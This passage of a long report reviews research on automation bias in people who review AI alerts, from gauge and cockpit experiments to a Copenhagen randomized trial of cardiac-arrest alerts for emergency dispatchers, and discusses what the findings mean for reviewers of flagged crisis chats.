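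| Aid | True alerts | False alerts | Missed failures | Response time after a true alert | Telling failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long to respond to a true alert as students with the perfect aid, and were slower even than students with no aid. They eventually confirmed 93% of the true alerts, so they seem to have double-checked each alert instead of ignoring it. But they also agreed with 35% of the false alerts, so their checking was not very good.

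The 1.3-second delay is the time it takes to recheck a gauge. A delay that short would not matter much in most conversations, but rechecking forty messages takes minutes. The alerts in this experiment were also fairly trustworthy by the standards of crisis detection, since 56% of them were real, compared with only 8% in the invented chatbot service.

As predicted, misses reduced reliance but did not affect compliance. False alarms reduced both. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid even when no alert was sounding, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. They did not need to, because their aid never missed a failure and the experimenters had told them which kind of error to expect.

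Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms might do more damage than misses because people notice them more easily. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) with 60 students, who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. A red or green cue came before each image, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were equally visible. False alarms still did more damage. The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how students responded to red ones, but when only 75% of the red cues were right, students gave no weight to the green cues, although 90% of those were correct.

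These students also did worse with the cues and images together than they would have done by following every cue. With the more accurate cues, doing so would have given a d′ of 3.03, but the students reached 2.05 in their first block with cues and 2.39 in their second. In contrast to the cockpit result, they made the decisions worse by trusting the aid too little.

Not every experiment finds false alarms more harmful than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses were enough to cut reliance sharply, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of alerts that were real. People may tolerate many false alarms if they are more afraid of missing something.

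A reviewer who sees only flagged chats can comply with alerts but cannot rely on their absence, though false alarms can still teach the reviewer to respond slowly. An operator can do both, and dispatchers in a randomized trial on live calls failed to act on some correct alerts. The finding that students neglected their steering to watch the gauge may carry over poorly to dispatchers, because a dispatcher who doesn't trust the absence of an alert just listens more closely to the caller, which is already part of the job.

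### People reviewing what AI has flagged

Newer experiments use language models and similar systems as the aid, and some more closely resemble a reviewer's work. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied a company's review of AI-generated video ads. Ads are very different from crisis chats, but the review procedure is similar. Software flags parts of an ad and gives reasons, and a person accepts or rejects each flag and adds anything the software missed.

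On the same 60 ads, reviewers who saw the flags marked the product as wrongly depicted in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who could not see them did so in 26% on average. One person reviewed these ads with flags and again two weeks later without them, and marked the product wrong in 57% of scenes the first time and 19% the second. Extra time does not explain the gap, because reviews without flags that took at least as long as a typical review with flags found a problem in 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority verdict with flags on the same ads.

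The flags more than doubled what people reported, but some of the additional marks may have been wrong. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product flags, while only 46% of the software's flags were correct on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. The ads in the main study probably had more real defects than that set, so a larger share of the flags there may have been correct. Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

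The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags about mispronounced words. A wrong pronunciation flag is easy to refute by playing the line again, whereas checking a flag about a subtly misshapen suitcase takes a careful comparison with the catalogue photos. If that explains the difference, crisis alerts are more like the suitcase flags, because a reviewer can't find out whether a writer was serious by replaying the message.

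The reviewer who worked both with and without flags also seemed to lose interest without them. Over the first, middle and last 20 ads, the share of scenes this person marked without flags fell from 25% to 21% to 12%, and the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the share stayed between 50% and 61%. These results come from one person looking at ads for the second time, and the steady share with flags could mean either that the reviewer stayed attentive or that they kept agreeing with the software.

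*Power Echoes* (2026) used material closer to a flagged chat. Fifty people judged online conflicts between parties of unequal power, some with AI-generated suggestions and some without. Unaided moderators favoured the more powerful party in five ways. The suggestions weakened most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another. An aid can therefore correct a reviewer on one kind of case and mislead the same reviewer on another, and an average over all cases would hide both effects.

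### Which remedies work

Some evidence supports having people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its decision before making their own. But judging first could also lead people to report fewer problems. The ad reviewers reported far fewer when they worked without flags, and one of them sped up and found fewer still. None of the experiments described here tested the arrangement a crisis service would use, in which people judge first, then see the alert and make a final decision.

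Showing reviewers the reasons for an alert has mixed effects. The ad reviewers accepted 90% of flags about garbled text on a product but 61% of those about its shape, colour or markings, even though each flag came with evidence. Garbled text is easy to see, so a reason may help most when it points to something the reviewer can check directly. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. These findings favour showing the reviewer of a flagged chat the worrying sentence and the lines around it, rather than a fluent paragraph about why the user seems to be at risk.

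It is less clear whether an alert should recommend an action or only describe the danger. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which wrong information from an aid worsened pilots' decisions about ice on the aircraft, and worsened them more when the aid also recommended a response. But in their own first experiment, with 56 students, automation bias was about the same whether the aid only named the fault, also listed the repairs, or carried them out on approval.

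The most encouraging result is for planted test cases, though it comes from a small experiment. In the space-capsule study, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. One early failure kept people checking for up to two hours. Their trust in the aid gradually rose again as it gave correct diagnoses, but they still opened about 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% in the other group.

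A service could copy this by planting false alerts in the queue, but it would have to tell reviewers how they did on each one. The students discovered the aid's mistake because the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. A reviewer who needlessly contacts someone's sister may never find out that the alert was wrong.

It would also have to choose the right kind of test case. The students' aid was almost always correct, so they needed a reminder that it could be wrong. If eleven alerts in twelve are false, reviewers already know this, and another false alert would only add to the cry-wolf effect. They are more likely to have stopped expecting real danger, so the useful test is a realistic simulated emergency that resembles the false alarms, with someone ready to step in before the reviewer phones a fictional relative.

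### Warnings, training and Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, override them, and stay alert to automation bias.

In the experiment with pairs, Skitka tested whether awareness reduces the bias. All 144 students were told that the aid could be wrong. One group was also told that they could check its instructions, and another that they must check them. A third group was told that they must check and had a short lesson on omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

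The on-screen reminder had no effect. Students who could check followed 64% of wrong instructions, and those who had to check followed 55%, which was not a reliable difference. Students who had a lesson about the errors followed 43%, an improvement of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but they still followed more than two wrong instructions in five minutes. The lesson did not reduce omission errors. Across all groups, students missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce.

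The experiments therefore give the legal requirement some support, but only for commission errors, and only when awareness comes from a specific lesson rather than a line of text on the screen. For a reviewer who sees only flagged chats, those are the only errors that training could prevent. The lack of any effect on omissions is more serious for a dispatcher. Knowing what to do is evidently not enough by itself, since the pilots knew and still shut down their engines.

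The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists another possible remedy, helping people form accurate expectations of a system's performance. This might have backfired in the cockpit experiment, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability and the truth would have given them more reason to follow it. Accurate expectations seem more useful where alerts are mostly wrong, as long as reviewers don't conclude that the next one is wrong too.

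Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, but this did not consistently help either.

### Students, gauges and real reviewers

People who take part in an experiment for course credit or a small fee have little reason to check carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three other studies of experts on familiar tasks found much weaker evidence of bias.

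This suggests that trained crisis counsellors would do better than the students, but the pilots are a strong counterexample because they were experts in a realistic cockpit, responding to a familiar kind of warning. A false fire warning also requires quick action, and shutting down one engine may have seemed the safer mistake. A reviewer who contacts a relative just in case is reasoning in the same way, and may be right to. An experiment that counts every such decision as an error can't show whether the reviewer is right, because it doesn't measure how much harm each kind of mistake does.

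The laboratory tasks also had correct answers that participants could find. The gauges were always accurate, and the students searching for a 3 learned after each image whether it was there. A flagged conversation may contain no line that shows whether the danger is real, and its reviewer may never find out what happened. Targets were also common in the alarm experiments, appearing in half of all trials. No participant had to stay alert through eleven false alarms for each real one, or keep doing so every working day for a year.

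The measured rates differ enough to matter in practice. In the earlier example of sending police to a user's home, the reviewer stopped 90% of false alerts. If reviewers instead followed more than about 30% of false alerts, and the other values stayed the same, the service would do better to ignore all its alerts. Skitka's students followed 65% of wrong instructions, the students with the false-alarm-prone gauge followed 35%, and the engineering students accepted 20% or 5% of wrong diagnoses, depending on whether they had seen the aid fail before. Some of these rates are above 30% and others are below it, so a service would have to measure how often its own reviewers follow false alerts.

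## Laboratory experiments on time pressure, interruption and late takeover

The people in those experiments already had the task in front of them when the aid gave its advice. A reviewer who receives a live alert may have just been reading another person's chat or talking to a caller, and has to decide before the flagged conversation ends.

### Deciding against a clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

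An estimate counted as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), both the AI and the expert were wrong, although the expert had been right alone. The countdown made no difference to this number, with 19 cases under time pressure and 19 without.

That 7% can't be compared with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. Skitka counted only the occasions when the aid was wrong, while the 560 estimates include many where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

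The countdown made the experts rely somewhat more on the AI. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it). This scale also counts movement away from the AI's estimate as reliance, but a second analysis that accounted for direction found a similar rise. Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that pressure makes automation bias more severe, because the misled experts missed the true percentage by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. With only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, that difference could easily be chance.

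Time pressure had a clearer effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Participants solved puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, about half of them with timers on the screen. One timer allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time ran out, but people could carry on.

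| AI advice | Timers | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy (best possible 1) | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| None | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Before the person's own answer | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Before the person's own answer | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| After the person's own answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| After the person's own answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

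Here "bad advice" includes recommendations of the second-best medicines. Without timers, it hardly mattered whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. With timers, those who saw the advice first followed much more of the bad advice, but their accuracy barely fell, presumably because they also accepted the good advice quickly.

This experiment tested judging first, which the experiments on alerts did not, and its results favour judging first when people are in a hurry. But judging first took a third longer. If the five-minute reviews in the earlier queue example also took a third longer, six reviewers could no longer keep up with 60 alerts an hour.

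Swaroop and colleagues had first tried a different design, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers did not reliably increase the share of bad advice that people followed (56% with timers, 51% without). People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Reviewers may likewise keep working fast after a busy hour ends.

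People who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard puzzles with timers, they scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about as well either way, so a service might save time by requiring a first opinion only from reviewers who need it. But the analysis was exploratory, and the idea would need to be tested on real reviewers.

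### Why hurry sometimes reduces reliance

Other experiments have mixed results, partly because relying on an aid can be sensible. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task. Time pressure made them depend more on the aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), found that the benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find. An alert stream in which 8% of alerts are real is too unreliable to depend on, even when the cases are hard.

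The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is rushed. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately limited the time people had to form a first answer and the time they then had to weigh the AI's suggestion. The effects of limiting time for the first answer varied by task. When people had less time to weigh the suggestion, they were less likely to follow it and tended to keep their own answer.

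People in a hurry may stay with whichever answer they had first, which would explain these findings. Swaroop and colleagues offer a similar explanation called anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they meet and adjust away from it, but stop too early when under pressure. This doesn't fully explain the results, since their answer-first group also followed slightly more bad advice with timers on.

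If the explanation is right, dispatchers and reviewers should make opposite mistakes. A dispatcher has usually formed a view of the call before an alert appears, and with only seconds to decide will probably keep it. A reviewer sees the alert before the conversation, so their first view comes from the alert. More time would then make dispatchers more likely to accept correct alerts and reviewers more likely to reject false ones.

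Asking for a first opinion can make people less willing to accept correct advice, even without a deadline. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one of the three experiments, some decisions came with advice only if the person's first answer contradicted the AI. People then followed the advice less, including when it was correct, and their overall accuracy was no better than when they saw the advice from the start. A crisis reviewer who has already written "joking" may be just as reluctant to change that assessment.

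### What an interruption costs

For a dispatcher in the middle of a call, an alert is also an interruption. Psychologists measure the disruption partly by the resumption lag, the time a person takes to resume the first task after finishing the second. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* cites earlier studies which found that interrupted people also work more slowly, make more mistakes and often forget to return to the first task.

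The lag in resuming a task after an interruption is short. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, it was between 0.49 and 0.64 seconds for a simple sequence of tasks, depending on where in the sequence the interruption came. The length of the interruption made no difference. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people carrying out an eight-step procedure from memory took 2.1 seconds to resume after a short interruption and 4.2 seconds after a long one.

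A few seconds matter little in a 15-minute queue, but both of those tasks stayed unchanged until the person returned. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* used a task that kept changing, in which people had to track certain moving dots among others. The longer the interruption, the fewer dots they could identify afterwards. After a 30-second interruption they identified 2.53 on average, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing.

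A phone call is more like the dots. If a dispatcher spends ten seconds reading an alert, the caller may mention the patient's breathing in that time and the dispatcher may never know. A text chat is easier to interrupt because the messages stay on the screen. None of these experiments involved a conversation, and they may overstate the harm of interrupting a dispatcher. An alert about a possible cardiac arrest concerns the call already in progress, so reading it does not take the dispatcher's mind off the patient. The dispatcher can also ask the caller to repeat something.

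Judging by the task sequences, holding an alert until the caller pauses would shorten the time taken to resume the task by a fraction of a second, though preventing missed words might be a larger benefit. When cardiac arrest is possible, even a short wait for a pause is hard to defend.

For reviewers, forgetting seems the greater danger. If a service always moves the highest-scoring alert to the front, it may pull a reviewer out of a half-read chat. When the reviewer returns, the earlier messages are still there, but the reviewer may have forgotten the impression they gave. If nobody returns, the outcome is worse than if the chat's alert had stayed in the queue, because the system lists that alert as under review.

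### Reacting and understanding

Partly automated cars pose a similar problem. The car drives itself until it meets something it cannot handle, then signals the driver, who may be reading or playing a game, to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button.

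Average takeover times in single experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so those drivers may have used the time they had. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster at their second takeover. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in their slides on the analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual drivers can be much slower than these averages, and that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

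A driver can take the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured how long drivers took to press the takeover button and how long they then needed to bring the car under control. Most of the variation came after the button press. Drivers pressed it after 3.1 seconds on average, and always within six. They needed another 3.9 seconds on average to bring the car under control, but the slowest took 21.

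Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured people's understanding of traffic directly. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were going faster or slower than their own. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but only up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

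The participants were young and did not have to drive, so the exact times may not apply on the road. But Lu and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which drivers needed at least eight seconds' warning, about three times the average takeover time, to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving all along.

Opening an alert corresponds to a driver grabbing the wheel. The time a service's reviewers take to open alerts is therefore a measure of reaction time, and it can improve even while the reviewers understand less.

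A reviewer probably needs much longer to understand an unfamiliar transcript than a driver needs to understand motorway traffic. The driver has seen such traffic often, can take in several cars at a glance, and needs to know only where they are and how fast they are moving. The reviewer has to read line by line, without knowing how this particular person talks. "I'm done" may refer to an essay, a marriage or the person's life, and the line that makes the meaning clear may be twenty messages away. The reviewer's one advantage is being able to reread the messages.

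### Watching for something that rarely happens

Long stretches without a real case may also dull a reviewer's attention. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In his clock test, people watched a moving hand and reported its occasional irregular jumps, and they missed more jumps as time passed. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that sessions lasted over two hours and that even highly motivated people could not stay attentive without making mistakes.

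Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found it in many other tasks, often in sessions of only 30 to 60 minutes. Researchers still disagree about what causes it, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the first 75 years of research.

*Beyond detection rate* explains that a detection rate can fall because watchers get worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of real cases at the start of a shift and wrongly acts on 20% of false alerts. Four hours later the figures are 60% and 8%. The reviewer now misses twice as many real cases, but by the standard measure (d′, about 1.7 both times) can tell them from false alerts as well as before. A break might not help this reviewer, who has come to expect alerts to be false, but a lower threshold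 for asking a colleague might.

To tell the two apart, a service has to know how its reviewers handle both real and false alerts. Testing with planted emergencies alone would show that this reviewer was missing more of them, but not why.

It is uncertain how far the clock test's results apply to paid work. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* points out that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and undemanding, so they may not describe office work well. The closest real job in this literature is probably network security analyst. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes analysts who sift through large numbers of software alerts, most of them false, and calls the work tedious and monotonous. That makes a decline plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how many threats analysts miss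 late in a shift.

Watching a livestream for trouble is similar to Mackworth's test. Reviewers of flagged chats instead rely on software to do the monitoring, and every alert gives them something new to read, some of it distressing. For them, a habit of dismissing alerts seems a more likely problem than boredom.

### Opening a long chat in the middle

No participant in these experiments had to open a stranger's conversation partway through and decide what to do, so applying the results to reviewers who do this is an inference.

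A flagged chat can easily run to 6,000 words when a chatbot writes long replies. At 240 words a minute, reading all of it takes 25 minutes, so a reviewer who has five minutes to read gets through a fifth of it. Most would sensibly start at the flagged message and work backwards.

That should show fairly quickly what the person is saying now, but it is less likely to show whether they are getting worse. Lu's participants needed longest to judge how fast the other cars were moving. A reviewer has a similar difficulty, because judging a change means comparing messages that may be far apart. Someone who writes "I can't do this any more" every Sunday night needs a different response from someone who has never written it before.

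Reviewers also read the software's assessment first, with a deadline running, and Swaroop's participants followed bad advice most often under those conditions. But a reviewer who has dismissed eleven alerts in a row may instead start by assuming the next one is a false alarm, even if the screen hides the score and category.

An AI-written summary would shorten the reading, but one experiment gives a reason for caution. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), led by Jiayin Zhi of the University of Chicago, people had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay from a set of unfamiliar documents. Those who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but tended to write worse ones when they had 30. In the 30-minute condition, they also remembered less of the documents than people who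 had no chatbot. Fu, writing for the university, adds that people who had the chatbot from the start went back to the documents less while writing.

A summary may therefore be useful when a reviewer would otherwise have time to read only a fifth of the chat, but it may be a poor substitute for reading the whole chat when time allows. It should link each statement to the message behind it, so that the reviewer can check it with one click.

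A reviewer may not need to read the whole chat before taking a first step. The woman in the invented example gave a plan and a deadline in a single message, which is enough for a reviewer to write to her if the chat is still open. Before the reviewer contacts her sister or the police, the most useful messages to look for are those that could reverse that decision. A reviewer with four minutes should probably read the messages just before the flagged one and leave last month's until after the call.

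## A randomized trial of alerts during live emergency calls

Unlike those experiments, a trial in Copenhagen tested alerts during real emergency calls. Researchers showed or hid each alert at random while callers described people whose hearts had stopped. The alerts made no clear difference to how many cardiac arrests the dispatchers recognised or how quickly they recognised them.

In cardiac arrest, every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of survival, and *To explain or not to explain?* describes survival as unlikely after 15 minutes without them. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). But many people in cardiac arrest still gasp, and callers and dispatchers often mistake the gasps for normal breathing. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues,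 2024) cites a review in which dispatchers recognised 79% of arrests overall, with individual studies ranging from 46% to 98%.

### From recordings to live calls

The trial grew out of a study of old recordings. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran software on 108,607 emergency calls that Copenhagen had received in 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software recognised 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers, and its median time to recognition was 44 seconds rather than 54. It also raised more false alarms, so only 20.9% of its alerts were real, compared with 33.0% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

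Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe a Swedish study of recorded calls in which software recognised 36% of cardiac arrests in the first minute and dispatchers recognised 25%. Over the whole call, they did equally well. The software caught 6% of arrests that the dispatchers had missed, and the dispatchers caught 4% that the software had missed.

Those figures come from a study of recordings, which compares the software with dispatchers who never saw its alerts. They make pairing the two look attractive, but any gain from installing the software in a dispatch centre depends on whether an alert changes what dispatchers do.

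### How the trial worked

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The dispatchers there are nurses and paramedics with six weeks' extra training. The software recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. When the probability passed a preset threshold, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see an alert.

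The alert appeared conspicuously on the dispatcher's main screen but did not otherwise interfere with the work. Dispatchers could ignore it. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. When the generator assigned an alert to be hidden, the system still recorded when it would have appeared.

Copenhagen received 226,130 calls in those 16 months, but the software processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small for the load. It flagged 5,847, of which 5,242 were eligible. The generator assigned 2,581 to a visible alert and 2,661 to a hidden one.

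Blomberg and colleagues then excluded 4,588 of these calls, nearly all because the national cardiac arrest registry showed that the alert had been false. The other 305 excluded calls were mostly real arrests that were unsuitable for a fair test, such as repeat calls about the same patient, calls from the police, and calls in which somebody had already started CPR. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

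Leaving out false alerts makes sense for measuring how many arrests dispatchers recognise, but it means the trial provides little evidence about commission errors. More than 2,000 false alerts appeared on dispatchers' screens and a similar number stayed hidden. Comparing the two groups could have shown how often a false alert led a dispatcher to send a crew needlessly, but the published results combine them.

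The trial also could not measure omission errors. Dispatchers had little reason to relax when no alert appeared, because the software was down for a quarter of calls, the trial hid half of its alerts, and it missed some arrests. At those rates, dispatchers would have seen an alert in only about a third of arrests. They might rely more on the absence of an alert if a service switched such a system on permanently.

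### What the alerts changed

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher missed it | 22 (6.9%) | 32 (9.5%) |
| Mean time to the software's alert | 1.39 min | 1.33 min |
| Mean time to the dispatcher's recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
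| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts because the article's figures are inconsistent. Its table gives 93.7% for the alert group but its text gives 93.1%, and one sentence swaps the counts 296 and 304.

The difference in recognition is 2.6 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, follows from the usual formula for two proportions:

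- standard error = √(0.931 × 0.069 ÷ 318 + 0.905 × 0.095 ÷ 336) ≈ 2.1 points
- interval = 2.6 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or about −1.6 to +6.8 points

The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that alerts are ineffective. The best estimate is that alerts prevented about eight misses among the 318 arrests with a visible alert, though the data are also consistent with 22 fewer misses or five more.

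The result on speed is firmer. Dispatchers would have recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner if they had accepted every alert the moment it appeared. The trial found almost no difference in recognition time, and the spread of times implies an uncertainty of about 15 seconds either way, so it comes close to ruling out a gain that large.

Dispatchers in the alert group missed 22 arrests, but they recognised about 90 others and gave no CPR instructions. Better alerts would not have helped in those 90 or so calls, because the dispatcher had already recognised the arrest. Some of the callers could not get to the patient, and others may have started compressions unprompted.

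### Why they changed so little

Part of the explanation is that the trial was designed to detect a gain that was impossible among the arrests it enrolled. Blomberg and colleagues planned for 356 arrests in each group, enough to be 95% sure of detecting a ten-point gain. They based the ten points on the gap between software and dispatchers in the old recordings. That gap covered all arrests, but the trial enrolled only those that the software had flagged. Dispatchers without an alert already recognised 90.5% of these, so recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 points, even if dispatchers had followed every alert.

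If the true gain is 2.6 percentage points, a trial of this size had less than a one-in-four chance of reaching significance. It would have needed about 1,750 cardiac arrests in each group for an 80% chance, which would have taken seven years at the Copenhagen trial's enrollment rate.

Of the 1,110 arrests in the calls the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the software 85.0%. The 77.5% and the 90.5% may not be strictly comparable, since evaluators listened to recordings only where the software had correctly flagged an arrest. Still, the flagged calls were probably clearer than the rest. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues summarise a later analysis of the arrests the software missed. The caller had presented a different condition in 31% of them and described normal breathing in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%. Dispatchers struggle with the same calls, so the software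 helped least with the calls where they most needed help.

Timing explains some of the rest, because the alert came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest themselves (22 seconds in the hidden group). In 20 seconds a dispatcher can notice a display, finish a question about breathing and hear the answer, and by then they already know what the alert indicates. But the short gap can't easily explain the 22 missed arrests. Alerts appeared on average 1.4 minutes into calls that lasted nearly seven minutes, so most of those dispatchers probably had several minutes to reconsider.

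The remaining explanation is that the dispatchers distrusted the software. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, which is what Bayes' rule gives at Copenhagen's base rate of 0.7%. The dispatchers' own suspicions were correct 55.8% of the time.

The 17.8% overstates how useful the alerts are to a dispatcher, because an alert that agrees with the dispatcher changes nothing. A better measure is how often the software is right when the two disagree. Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 flagged arrests and responded to 1,519 false alerts with less than a full cardiac arrest response. On those figures, the software was right in about 3% of disagreements. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the 305 other exclusions could include further missed arrests, but dispatchers who disagreed with the software were nearly always correct.

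Dispatchers also had few chances to learn that an alert could be valuable. The whole centre received about five alerts a day, four of them false. At the hidden group's miss rate, about two alerts a month would have pointed to an arrest that a dispatcher was about to miss.

This is plausible, but the trial has no direct evidence of what dispatchers thought. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, which the timings support, and regret not training them more. The results would have been the same whether dispatchers distrusted the display, overlooked it or were too busy to read it. In the gauge experiment with frequent false alarms, distrust of the aid made students slower than with no aid. Dispatchers in Copenhagen showed no such slowdown, perhaps because they kept questioning the caller whatever the screen showed.

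The alerts also came without reasons. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the system as its example of a tool that does not explain how it reached a prediction. A dispatcher who had just heard "yes, he's breathing" might have reacted differently if the alert had quoted the caller's word "snoring".

Blomberg and colleagues also say that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and got better at the calls where the alert was hidden. That would shrink the difference between the groups, but the size of this effect can't be estimated from the trial.

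### What obedience would have cost

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, including false ones, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The number of ambulances sent this way would have risen by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

By the reasoning used earlier for police visits, dispatchers should act on an alert if recognising one cardiac arrest is worth more than 28 times the harm of a needless ambulance trip. Because cardiac arrest kills within minutes, that threshold seems easily met, at least while ambulances are available. The dispatchers were therefore probably wrong to ignore the alerts, even though their doubts were usually correct.

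The calculation leaves out the physician-staffed vehicle that the protocol also sent, because the 2.7% counts only ambulances. It also does not account for patients who may still die after recognition, or for the 90 who received no CPR instructions despite it.

The trial's instructions offered a choice between ignoring the alert and sending two vehicles. In principle, a third option was to ask once more about the patient's breathing, which would have taken a few seconds.

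Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) also carried out an ethical assessment of the system, *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, using an EU expert group's guidelines for trustworthy AI. They present their team of philosophers, lawyers, doctors and engineers as independent, although two of the trial's authors, Blomberg and Christensen, co-wrote the assessment. The entry in the OECD's *Assessing the trustworthiness of the use of machine learning* (2023) calls it a self-assessment that independent experts conducted jointly with the main stakeholder. The assessment is better read as an informed internal review than as an outside audit.

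*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to interview ambulance service staff and others in Wales about the safety of cardiac arrest alerts. Such interviews could help separate distrust from the other explanations, but two of the paper's authors work for Corti, the Danish company that makes the software.

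### A trial in which dispatchers followed the software

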